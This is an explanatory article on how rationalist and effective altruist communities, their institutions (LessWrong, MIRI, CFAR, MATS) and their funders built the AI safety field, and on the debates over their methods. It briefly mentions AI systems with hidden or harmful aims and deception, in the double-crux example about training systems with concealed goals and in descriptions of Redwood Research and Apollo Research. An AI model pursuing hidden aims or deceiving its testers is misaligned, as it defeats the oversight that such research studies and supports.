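# How rationalist and effective altruist communities built the AI safety field, and the dispute over their methods

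## The communities, their institutions and their money

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, built much of the field. Since the 2000s they have run many of its forums and training programmes, and donors close to them have supplied most of its charitable money. Their interest in AI comes from concern about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

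The rationalist community grew around the website LessWrong. Its members try to reason more accurately by studying probability and cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists find in human judgement. Members of the effective altruism (EA) movement use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, and direct careers and donations accordingly. Its causes include malaria, the treatment of farm animals, pandemics and AI. The rationalists have no such list of causes, but AI was a concern from the start because the founder of LessWrong had already founded an institute devoted to it.

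The two communities share many members and friendships, but surveys suggest that the overlap is only partial. In 2014, 31% of the effective altruists who answered one survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong. By 2020 that figure had fallen to 8.2%. In a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 664 of 3,060 (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists.

Both communities also treat a probability as a statement of how confident a person is, which makes it reasonable to put a number on an event that can happen only once, such as a nuclear war this century. They judge such numbers by calibration, meaning that about 70% of the claims someone holds with 70% confidence should prove true. To make choices, both communities use expected value, which multiplies the size of an outcome by its probability. By that measure, a one-in-a-hundred chance of saving 10,000 lives is worth as much as saving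 100 lives for certain. People who reason this way take even a small chance of human extinction very seriously, which is a large part of why the effective altruism movement, associated with mosquito nets, also came to fund AI research.

Capacity-building, or field-building, is work that increases the number or ability of people in a field instead of doing the field's research. Most of the organisations below do it in some form.

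### From a mailing list to a workshop business

In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, was active on a mailing list for extropians, who were enthusiasts of future technology. He split off his own list, SL4, for ideas he thought most people found too shocking to discuss coherently. The main topic was machine intelligence at or above the human level, including whether it would be dangerous by default. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with donations from Brian and Sabine Atkins.

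The institute was founded to speed up the arrival of advanced AI. Yudkowsky then came to believe that such systems could threaten humanity, and by 2005 the institute had moved to Silicon Valley and was working on how to identify and manage the risks, a subject that most scientists in the field ignored at the time. It was still small in 2011, when its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. It sold its old name, along with a conference it ran, and in January 2013 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For most of its life MIRI did technical research on how to design a "friendly" AI, but since 2023 it has put policy and public campaigning first.

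People on SL4 who agreed about the importance of AI kept reasoning poorly about it, so Yudkowsky turned to writing about reasoning itself. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main contributors to a new group blog, Overcoming Bias, and over the next three years he wrote the long series of essays that readers call the Sequences. In February 2009 he moved them to their own site, LessWrong, where anyone could post and comment.

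The Sequences cover many subjects, but their centre is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its simplest form, the rule multiplies the initial odds of a hypothesis by how much more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Someone who thinks a claim 20% likely gives it odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false brings the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%. The essays recommend holding beliefs by degrees and changing them by an amount that fits the evidence, though hardly anyone does the calculation in daily life.

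Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial in which Harry approaches magic as a scientist would, and its chapters directed readers to LessWrong. A quarter of the 1,636 people who answered a 2013 survey of the site's readers had found it through the story. From 2013 much of the community's attention moved to Slate Star Codex, a blog by the LessWrong contributor Scott Alexander. LessWrong revived after a rebuild in 2018, the same year the AI Alignment Forum launched as its curated sister site for technical work.

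Julia Galef, Anna Salamon, Michael Smith and Andrew Critch founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) in Berkeley in 2012 as a spin-off of MIRI. CFAR extended the project from writing to teaching, and sold workshops in techniques drawn from psychology, behavioural economics and decision theory. By its own count, it held about 60 of them between 2012 and early 2020. In 2016 it narrowed its mission to people working on AI risk, and in 2025 it started again with a revised programme.

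### Careers, students and training programmes

Effective altruism took shape over the same years, more among philosophers and donors than among programmers. It got its name in 2011, and its best-known thinkers are Peter Singer and two Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord. The Centre for Effective Altruism promotes the movement worldwide. 80,000 Hours publishes career advice, keeps a job board, and advises people one to one. Student groups at universities such as Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard did much of the recruiting, through reading groups, retreats and friendships.

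The career of Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, shows how these pieces worked together. A grantmaker published his account of it in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Nanda read the Harry Potter story at 14 and through it found LessWrong and EA. At 17 or 18 he met members of the community in person at ESPR, a summer camp. At Cambridge he spent time with the EA group but still expected to go into finance. In his second year, a call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could try AI safety without committing his life to it, and put him in touch with people who did the work. He then did a year of internships and took a job at the AI company Anthropic. The grantmaker chose such accounts as illustrations, so they cannot show how common this path was.

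Groups devoted to AI alone came later. When Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, arrived at Harvard as a freshman, the university had no formal AI safety group. Seven to ten people met each week in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. A formal group, the Harvard AI Safety Team, succeeded that circle, and Wu went on to direct it.

In the 2020s the field added something closer to professional training. In MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), newcomers work for a period under the supervision of an experienced researcher. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder made its first grant to what became MATS, $250,000, in 2019, when the programme was a side project of some students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The first cohort had five fellows, and the programme had no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes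 around 100 scholars at a time, several times a year, and admits between 4% and 7% of applicants.

BlueDot Impact, which started in 2022, works at an earlier stage and a larger scale, offering online courses to people who are still learning what the field is. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches the narrower skill of machine-learning engineering so that people can take technical jobs in alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue the aims their designers intend. Open Philanthropy's 2025 support for ARENA was about $1.04 million, according to its grant description, which is reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*.

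Berkeley remained the place where many of these people met. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, used to run shared offices for people in the field. In late 2022 it began buying a former hotel, the Rose Garden Inn, which it turned into a conference campus called Lighthaven. Constellation, also in Berkeley, is a research centre that houses several AI safety organisations. It also runs fellowships and workshops, and visitors come partly to talk to the people who work there. Wu named the opportunity to visit Constellation among the important influences on his career.

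### Who paid

Nearly all of this depended on a few very rich people. The largest funder began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. The partnership became Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tuna and Moskovitz still provide most of the money. In 2025 the organisation directed over $1 billion across about a dozen causes, one of which is AI.

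Coefficient Giving has funded AI safety since 2015. According to its letter, the field was then so small that the grants went mainly to early research centres and to "talent pipelines", programmes that bring in and prepare new people. It also gave MIRI about $2.1 million over two years from 2019 and a further $7.7 million from 2020.

A separate capacity-building team now handles the pipelines. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 with 11 staff, a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers. The team funds MATS, BlueDot Impact, Constellation, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and many university groups. It defines the work broadly. UC Santa Cruz's *Open call*, a notice of the team's grant programme for researchers, mentions media projects, online infrastructure, career advice, and coworking and event spaces,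 and puts the average grant at around $300,000.

The sums have since grown fast. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that grantmaking reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building together, and expects more than $1 billion for 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. In March 2026 the chief executive had warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. The new total does not list capacity-building separately, so $150 million remains the latest figure for that team, and its 2026 spending may be much higher.

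Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the other long-standing donor. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, founded in 2019, organises grant rounds for him. Tallinn and a panel of recommenders enter numerical estimates of how much good each additional sum would do at each organisation, and the fund calculates the grants from those estimates. The round totals in the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* add up to about $2 million in 2019, $19 million in 2021, $42 million in 2023 (including some $10 million from an allied programme) and $24 million in 2024. For 2025, the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists about $34 million. An outside tally, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, assigned 86% of that to AI.

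Other funders have joined them, and *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for grant-seekers, estimates how much they give. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. The table's figures for Coefficient Giving and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund come from those organizations, and the rest come from the bulletin.

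| Funder | What it is | AI safety grants, 2025 | Expected, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly for Moskovitz and Tuna | $351 million | Over $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn (all causes) | $34 million | $20–40 million |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
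| Schmidt Sciences | Foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

Even with a wide margin of error, one organisation supplied well over half of the field's charitable money in 2025.

### The FTX Future Fund

For most of 2022 the field seemed set to have a third major funder. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he had gone into finance because of "earning to give", the EA idea that some people do the most good by taking a highly paid job and donating the proceeds. His fortune once exceeded $22 billion, and he had promised to give all of it away.

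The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, planning to spend at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, within a year. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by 1 September. That was about nine times what Tallinn's fund distributed in all of 2022, though the Future Fund also paid for work on pandemics and other causes. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* gives a lower figure of around $100 million in grants, possibly because some awards never reached the recipients.

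Some of the money went to the movement's own institutions. The Centre for Effective Altruism received $13.9 million, and Longview $15 million. Kahn pointed out that Nick Beckstead, the Future Fund's chief executive, and MacAskill, an adviser to the fund, both also advised Longview.

FTX collapsed in November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November, writing in an open letter that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried had deceived him, and that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the principles of effective altruism. Moskovitz was more critical of the movement, saying that EA had either encouraged the conduct or supplied a convenient excuse for it, and that both were bad.

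FTX's bankruptcy estate then asked grantees to return money. Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, according to Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations*. An internal investigation found no evidence that its trustees had known of the fraud. After the settlement, Effective Ventures announced in *EV updates* that it would turn its projects into separate legal entities. The estate also sought about $5 million from Lightcone. Lightcone said its FTX grants came to around $4 million, and it had spent nearly all of that money before the collapse.

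### A more direct way in

*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* suggests that before 2023, many more of the people now doing useful work in AI safety came to it through effective altruism, and that it has since become more common to encounter AI safety first. This is the impression of its author, a grantmaker, who offers no figures. The author sees a great many applicants and careers, but mostly those connected to one funder.

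Several things make the shift plausible. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people could worry about AI without first being persuaded by a philosophical argument about future generations. The recent books, essays and videos that the same grantmaker lists as influential, such as *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, address a general audience and discuss AI from the start. A student can now join an AI safety group, take a BlueDot course and apply to MATS without attending an EA meeting. The FTX scandal may also have put some people off the EA label, though it is unclear how many. But donors and organisations with roots in the older communities still fund much of this newer route.

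People in and around these institutions disagree about what their effort should aim at. CFAR exists to act on the view that good judgement is the scarce resource, because people who reason badly about an unfamiliar danger can make it worse. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team puts more weight on numbers. It holds that the field needs many more able people and that well-run programmes can find and prepare them. Those who want growth disagree about whether to build a small network of carefully chosen specialists or a broad public movement. Some critics of all these approaches argue that recruiting for safety has mostly strengthened the AI companies by bringing talent and prestige to capabilities research, which aims to make AI systems more powerful rather than safer. Others object that the field is insular and ideologically narrow. They also argue that close-knit groups with few funders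 encourage deference, the habit of adopting a belief because trusted people hold it, and have harmed some of their own members.

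## The case for improving how people reason

Many rationalists believe that poor thinking holds AI safety back more than a shortage of people does. Their programme for improving reasoning goes back to *The Craft and the Community*, a series of essays that Yudkowsky wrote in March and April 2009, just after LessWrong opened. He offered it as a list of tasks and warnings for anyone who later tried to build a community that got steadily better at reasoning. According to LessWrong's introduction, the series left open whether people can learn rationality at all, how much they can improve, and how anyone could be confident that a particular technique had caused the improvement.

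### The 2009 programme

*Raising the Sanity Waterline*, published on 12 March 2009, begins with religion, which Yudkowsky regarded as a failure of reasoning. He argued that if every trace of religion vanished tomorrow, the larger failures that had made it possible would remain. He compared religion to a dead canary in a coal mine, since removing the bird would leave the gas. He therefore asked what one could teach people, without mentioning religion, that would improve their reasoning until religion stopped seeming credible to them. The waterline is a society's general standard of reasoning, and raising it would submerge many bad beliefs together.

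Yudkowsky applied the same thought to campaigning in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*. He wrote that some causes, such as atheism and the legalisation of marijuana, make sense only to people who reason a little better than usual. He considered his own institute an extreme case, which is why he had turned to "the job of creating rationalists". He said it was fine that many of them would never work on AI. If atheists and drug reformers also taught some general reasoning, he argued, each cause would gain supporters from the others' efforts.

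The arrangement required supporters to be able to stop talking about their own cause "even though it is the best cause ever", and to argue about priorities only in forums set aside for that. Yudkowsky also doubted that such arguments won many people over. He had heard that one organisation got little response when it told donors that its work was the best thing they could do, while the X-Prize Foundation did very well by offering them a cool thing to do. This advice fits poorly with effective altruism, whose members routinely compare causes.

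Other essays in the series describe how the project could fail. Martial artists who never test their skills in a real fight have to trust their teachers, and schools of psychotherapy multiplied when hardly anyone was checking whether they worked. A school of rationality without tests would likewise gain prestige from the number of its students. Yudkowsky wanted three kinds of test. A school could take on a real problem, such as running a hedge fund, though success would not show which of its lessons had helped. Researchers could run an experiment on a hundred students. And organisations would need a way to assess individuals that worked even when people had strong reasons to cheat. He also warned that no theorem guarantees that each small improvement in reasoning leads to better results, so a half-trained rationalist might do worse than an untrained one.

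### From clear thinking to AI research

The argument linking general reasoning to AI safety starts from the errors people make about large, unfamiliar dangers. Yudkowsky discussed these errors in "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", a talk at his institute's 2009 conference. One was the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable when it has more detail, although every added detail makes it less probable. A film plot in which a hacker corrupts a military computer that then seizes power may feel more likely than the bare claim that people will lose control of an AI system, but the bare claim covers that plot and every other way people could lose control. The New Atlantis (2009), a magazine that reported on the talk, found the example ridiculous because "plausible" does not mean "probable". That is a fair point about ordinary speech, but the psychologists Amos Tversky and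 Daniel Kahneman had asked people directly which of two statements was more probable, and most still chose the detailed one.

Next, people who make fewer of these errors should be better at judging an argument about an unprecedented danger. Yudkowsky expected many of them to conclude that the risk from AI was serious. For anyone who does not already agree with him, this expectation is the weakest part of the argument, because a community that expects good reasoners to reach a certain conclusion may start to treat agreement as a sign of good reasoning.

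Anna Salamon made the case for the last step, which is about research. She had replaced Galef as president of CFAR in 2016, according to EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality*. That December, Salamon (2016) wrote in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* that efforts on AI safety were "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" than by the number of people who endorsed the cause or acted on it. Epistemology here means how a group forms and tests its beliefs. She reasoned that making AI safe is a research problem, and that nobody yet had "copyable opinions" that would solve it. If somebody did, it would make sense to persuade as many people as possible to adopt them. Until then, recruits who simply adopt the field's current views bring it no closer to an answer.

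Salamon called the usual outreach "signal boosting", in which people who think they are right try to get everyone else to repeat their opinions. CFAR would instead do "Brier boosting", named after the Brier score, a measure of forecasting accuracy. It would teach general thinking skills to fairly few people: AI researchers and students who wanted to think better, effective altruists choosing careers, and "rationality geeks" who cared about how thinking works. She asked readers whether they would rather reason badly themselves or be killed by a scientist or policy-maker who reasoned badly.

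She wanted to improve how people thought together as well as alone. *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops*, CFAR's later notice of its revised programme, gives a reason for this: people let themselves think in a certain way when they have companions willing to think that way with them.

Salamon gave no measurements to show that poor thinking was the bigger constraint. In a footnote, she explained that "we believe" meant that CFAR would plan as though the claim were true, and that individual staff might disagree. She made this bet when the field was small and its research problems were poorly defined. The case for it is strongest under those conditions, because newcomers to a settled field can contribute by following established methods.

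In the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, which Salamon posted nine days later, one reader challenged the idea that AI experts needed this kind of help. The reader argued that the people with most influence over AI safety would be those who knew a lot about AI, and that anyone who has mastered a difficult subject has already shown an ability to think well. Knowledge of a subject, in this view, usually matters more than general skill. The reader suggested that if AI safety also raised philosophical questions, AI experts should work with philosophers, as doctors do in medical ethics.

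Another reader answered with a story about Kahneman, who once led a team writing a school textbook on judgement and decision-making. The team estimated that it needed about two years. Kahneman then asked its curriculum expert how similar teams had done, and learned that about 40% had never finished and none had taken less than seven years. The team carried on, and the book took eight more years. Evidently even experts in human error can fail to apply what they know to their own plans. But if studying a bias for years did not protect Kahneman from it, a CFAR workshop of a few days might not protect anyone else. Others in the thread replied that training could make people less prone to an error without making them immune.

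Some people in the field agree that thinking is the bottleneck but would improve a different part of it. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argues in *thomas larsen's shortform* that people overrate Bayesian reasoning and underrate the search for good concepts. When he learned calculus, he writes, he mostly acquired new ideas and then reasoned with them, rather than revising the probabilities of statements he already understood. Bayes' theorem helps people choose between hypotheses but not come up with them. Under Salamon's original post, Alyssa Vance made a related suggestion, that CFAR should train people to generate more hypotheses. A friend of hers had proposed founding a country in Antarctica by melting the ice with nuclear power. Vance thought the idea was stupid, but about six months later the same friend had a profitable business plan.

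### Whether CFAR should stay neutral

Salamon's announcement caused a dispute because many supporters had understood CFAR to be neutral between causes, teaching people to pursue whatever aims they had. But the 2016 change partly made public a priority that already existed. CFAR's first training camps in 2012, when it was still legally part of MIRI, included a class or two on AI safety. CFAR then dropped the subject from its general workshops, but in 2015 it ran a summer programme for MIRI, and *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* records a recommended grant of $111,757 that year for a workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students".

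The fullest objection came from a lawyer who had attended one of the early training camps and now expected to stop donating. The lawyer argued that if CFAR's leaders officially held that AI risk mattered most, and worked and socialised mainly with people who agreed, they would be tempted to develop only methods of reasoning that supported that conclusion. They would also miss methods that a different sort of person might invent. The lawyer also considered AI risk a poor subject for testing a method, because anyone working on climate change can check the global temperature, as can the public, but people trying to prevent a future AI catastrophe have no comparable measurement. The lawyer was happy for CFAR to run special courses for AI researchers, and objected only to making them the organisation's purpose.

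Others worried that the new focus would keep some people away. One reader of *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* had enjoyed a workshop that May, but had been willing to attend partly because CFAR seemed separate from MIRI, whose AI work the reader doubted. Another agreed that AI safety was important but feared that participants would now feel more pressure to accept the community's view of it without thinking it through. This reader proposed two organisations, one for rationality in general and one for AI, much as Open Philanthropy had separated from GiveWell. Salamon replied that there was probably not enough money or staff for both.

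Defenders of the change argued that people coordinate better when everyone in a group knows that the rest share its aim. As an example of what CFAR had done for AI safety, they also pointed to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with existential risk, whose leaders and volunteers had attended CFAR workshops. The institute then held a conference that brought Elon Musk together with leading AI researchers, and Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. No one can know how much of this would have happened without the workshops. But the institute's leaders and volunteers had attended while CFAR still presented itself as neutral, so the example supports the lawyer's side at least as well as Salamon's.

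Salamon replied that CFAR could stay neutral in some ways but not in others. Staff would give students all the information the students would want, even if staff thought it misleading. They would introduce students to skilled thinkers whatever those thinkers believed, and would let students develop their own values and arguments. As a general test, CFAR should do nothing to students that would work less well if the students knew the reasoning behind it. But she wrote that CFAR was too small to serve every use of rationality equally.

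Salamon also admitted that she had handled the matter badly. Galef and another co-founder, whom she called Val, had joined in 2012 intending to build a neutral organisation. Salamon blamed poor planning rather than deception, and expected a simpler mission to make honesty easier.

Her safeguards address the fear that CFAR would manipulate its students. They do less about the lawyer's main complaint, because instructors can be completely open with students and still spend years refining only the methods that suit one cause. Salamon kept the general workshops going, partly because she thought people doing varied things improved the art of rationality, and partly because CFAR needed the fees. By 2022 she was asking why CFAR had not made more progress on that art.

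### Double crux

CFAR taught a technique called double crux for disagreements that ordinary argument does not settle. A crux is a belief that someone's view depends on, so changing the belief would change the view. The two people look for a belief that is a crux for both of them, then investigate it together.

Suppose that Maria thinks people will probably lose control of advanced AI within 20 years, and Tom thinks they almost certainly will not. Each first asks what would change their own mind, rather than listing reasons and attacking the other's. Maria realizes that she expects companies to release systems with dangerous aims that no test has revealed. If she came to believe that tests would reveal them, she would stop expecting people to lose control of AI. Tom realizes that he has been assuming engineers will catch such faults before release, as they usually do with aircraft. If he learned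 that they could not, he would share Maria's worry. Their double crux is whether tests will reliably expose dangerous aims before a system is released.

They can now set aside the original question and look for evidence on this narrower one. They might agree on an experiment in which one team trains AI systems to have hidden aims and a second team tries to discover those aims. Maria should worry less if the second team finds nearly all of them, and Tom should worry more if it misses many. The exercise can also show that they chose the wrong belief. Tom may hear that the second team failed and still feel safe, because he thinks the systems will be too weak to do much damage. In that case his real crux was how powerful the systems will be, and they start again from there.

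Double crux works best when each person's view depends on one or two beliefs. Many opinions about AI rest on a dozen considerations, none decisive alone, so there may be no crux to find. The technique also doesn't correct mistakes that both people share, since neither has a reason to raise them. It is therefore more useful between communities than within one. When CFAR changed its mission, Galef was planning a small spin-off called Convergence, which would run double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology and academia. Convergence would operate under CFAR but take no position on AI.

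### Keeping score

Calibration training works on one person's judgement at a time. People record probabilities for claims that can be checked later, then compare their confidence with the results. The Brier score summarises the record as the mean of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

If someone gives ten claims a probability of 90% each and seven prove true, each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The total is 2.5, and the score is the mean, 0.25. If the same person had said 70% each time, the score would have been 0.21.

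| Forecast for every claim | Added by each true claim | Added by each false claim | Score when seven of ten are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The overconfident forecaster knew something, since seven of the ten claims were true, but scored no better than someone who knew nothing and gave 50% to every claim. A very good Brier score requires knowledge as well as calibration. A forecaster who could tell the claims apart, and gave 90% to the seven true ones and 10% to the three false ones, would score 0.01.

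Jonah Sinick, commenting on Salamon's post, thought the Brier score was the wrong measure to name a strategy after, partly because it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If an event happens, a person who gave it one chance in a hundred adds about 0.98 to their total, and a person who gave it one in a million adds about 1.00, even though the second person was far more wrong. Sinick preferred a logarithmic score, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With natural logarithms, the two penalties are about 4.6 and 13.8. This matters in the study of existential risk, where much of the disagreement is about whether a catastrophe is unlikely or almost impossible.

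No scoring rule can settle that disagreement in advance. Forecasters can find out within months whether they were right about the next AI model or a pending law, but nobody could score a forecast of human extinction that came true. Training on short-term questions helps people reason about AI risk only if the skill carries over to questions that can't be checked quickly, or at all.

### LessWrong as a filter

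LessWrong is an attempt to raise the standard of reasoning through the rules of a website. In "Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism", one of the last essays in the 2009 series, Yudkowsky argued that good online communities die mainly because they refuse to defend themselves against bad contributions. He wrote that academics dislike censorship, but that universities already keep most people out by charging a great deal to enter. On LessWrong, readers would filter posts and comments by voting them up or down. The votes on a user's contributions add up to a running score called karma.

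The site has since given users with high karma more powerful votes, and anyone can cast a strong vote on something they consider especially good or bad. Comments have two separate scores, one for how much they add to the discussion and one for how much readers agree with them, so a reader can reward a careful argument while registering disagreement with its conclusion. The extra weight for established users makes it harder for a crowd of newcomers to change the site's standards, but it also gives people whose opinions were popular in the past more say over which opinions do well now.

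LessWrong also relies on moderators, who check new users' first contributions and decide which posts belong on the front page, favouring writing of lasting interest that aims to explain rather than persuade. The site limits how often people can post if readers keep voting them down, and established authors can remove comments from their own posts. The Alignment Forum is stricter, as anyone can read it but only approved members can post there directly. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, where a wider group can comment, and moderators or members can move good comments to the Forum. This system is faster and more open than the outside peer review that some critics want the field to use, but most of the people judging the work belong to the same community.

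Votes on a new post partly reflect how exciting it seems that week. To correct for this, LessWrong has held a review every winter since 2019, in which users reassess posts from the previous calendar year. They first vote to nominate posts that have proved valuable, then write reviews, and a final vote produces a ranking. Authors can also use the reviews to say what they now think they got wrong. By then, a reader may know whether an idea turned out to be true or whether anyone used it. Few journals reassess their old articles this way, though the voters are again mostly people who liked the site enough to keep using it.

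AI has made filtering harder, because a fluent post used to be some evidence that a person had thought about it. In March 2025, LessWrong published a policy that let people write with the help of AI but held them responsible for the result. As a rough guide, they were to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, leave out anything they had not verified or did not understand, and avoid the stereotypical AI assistant style.

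This filtering may discourage original work. John Maxwell, another commenter on Salamon's post, wrote that LessWrong had often been hard on posts it considered bad, which made people more nervous about sharing new ideas. People can't easily tell in advance whether an idea is good, and most need to have many poor ones before a good one. He recommended keeping a private notebook.

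## The case for recruiting and training more people

Salamon wanted CFAR to help a fairly small number of people think better, because the field had no finished answers to spread. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team imagines someone who can spend a little time either working on AI safety or persuading an equally talented friend to take up the work for life. Persuading the friend almost doubles what the first person adds over a lifetime, because two careers now go into the problem and persuading the friend took only a small part of one of them. People in the field call this the multiplier effect.

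The grantmaker calls this version of the argument naive because it assumes that the friend's career is worth at least as much as the work the first person gives up, and that it is feasible to persuade people of similar ability. The grantmaker thinks deliberate efforts to change people's careers often succeed, although careers depend so much on chance that such efforts could easily fail. The evidence comes from surveys and conversations in which people in the field named particular programmes as major influences. For the first assumption, the grantmaker relies mainly on intuition and admits having no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

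The grantmaker still concludes in the post that many of the people whom the larger safety organisations only just hire could found a capacity-building organisation or join one early, and would do more good there. These larger organisations include Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful aims, the evaluator METR, and Anthropic's safety teams. The grantmaker made a similar move after starting in 2021 with a week split between technical research grants and capacity-building grants. The capacity-building work seemed several times as valuable, perhaps ten times, and became the whole job. The grantmaker thinks the gap has since narrowed because there is now more good technical work to fund.

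When the grantmaker put the claim to Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, he said he did not know how many new hires had the ability, but that those who did should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that people underrate capacity-building, but put more weight on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. His approach suits the training programmes better, because they need working researchers as mentors. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If researchers left their research en masse to run programmes, the fellows would have no mentors.

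Few people currently choose field-building. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, it typically pays less than technical work, counts for less with employers outside the field and has no standard way in. One policy institute received thousands of applications for a round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job helping to run it. A commenter on the grantmaker's post suggested that the funder insure promising people by paying them $2,000 to $5,000 a month if they tried field-building, failed and could not find another decent job. Another commenter expected donors connected with Anthropic to give the field much more money soon. Good people and projects would then be scarcer than money, and programmes that produce them take time to set up.

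### What the gain depends on

A simple model shows how much the argument needs. Suppose an organiser gives up a year of research to run a programme. The gain, measured in years of work as good as the organiser's own, is

Gain = m × c × h × q

In the table, m is the number of people who move into the field, and c is the share of those moves that the programme caused. Each person contributes h useful years, and q is the quality of their work relative to the organiser's. The organiser gives up one year, so the programme is worth running if the gain is above 1. The numbers are all invented.

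| Case | m | c | h | q | Gain in organiser-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.7 | 7 |
| The programme caused fewer of the moves | 4 | 0.25 | 5 | 0.7 | 3.5 |
| Recruits have fewer useful years | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Both | 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Every row has the same number of recruits with the same ability, yet the gain falls from seven years to little more than one. In the last row, the programme is worthwhile only if it caused at least about 18% of the moves.

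Organisers can count the people who took their course and now work in AI safety, but they cannot observe what those people would have done without it. 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, whose courses have reached over 7,000 people, almost 1,000 of whom now work full-time in the field. 80,000 Hours reasons that even if the courses made each of those thousand only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot has in effect produced nearly 100 careers with a staff of seven. That is about 14 careers per employee, but the 10% is an assumption, and at 1% the figure would be 1.4.

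80,000 Hours also estimates that just "over a thousand" people worked full-time on risks from advanced AI in 2025. If nearly a thousand of BlueDot's former students hold such jobs, then taking a BlueDot course has become normal for people entering the field, and many of them would probably have entered it without the course.

Multiplying averages can mislead too. Suppose two of the four recruits in the favourable case do excellent work, at 1.1 times the organiser's quality, and would have joined the field anyway. The other two do weak work, at 0.3, and joined because of the programme. The share who joined because of the programme is still 0.5 and the average quality is still 0.7, so the formula still gives 7. But the programme added only two people for five years at 0.3, which comes to 3. This could easily happen, since able and determined people tend to enter the field without help. The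 formula could also understate the programme's effect, because the most able people have the most alternatives and may need the most persuading.

The model leaves out what recruits give up. One reader of the grantmaker's post asked why someone with ten years' experience feeding the homeless should work on AI safety, and said they had met dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to switch regardless of their background. Another replied that two doctors with strong public health careers were now doing exceptional work on AI risk, but didn't mention what public health lost when they left.

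The gain in this model also cannot fall below zero, though some recruits do harm. They may put off possible allies, misrepresent the field's ideas or end up working on capabilities at AI companies. The grantmaker counts Bankman-Fried's actions among the "substantial negatives" of past work on catastrophic risks, but guesses that the work has been very positive overall.

### From a reading group to a job

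Adam Kaufman, a member of Redwood's technical staff, is one of the people whose careers the grantmaker describes. He had long thought that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be frightening, but assumed nobody would build it in his lifetime.

For many others, the first step was something they read or watched. In 2015, during Marius Hobbhahn's first week at university, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He later founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Books and videos select for people willing to follow a long and strange argument on their own. They cost very little per reader or viewer, but a few works get most of the attention. The grantmaker warns that most people who make them should not expect to reach a large audience.

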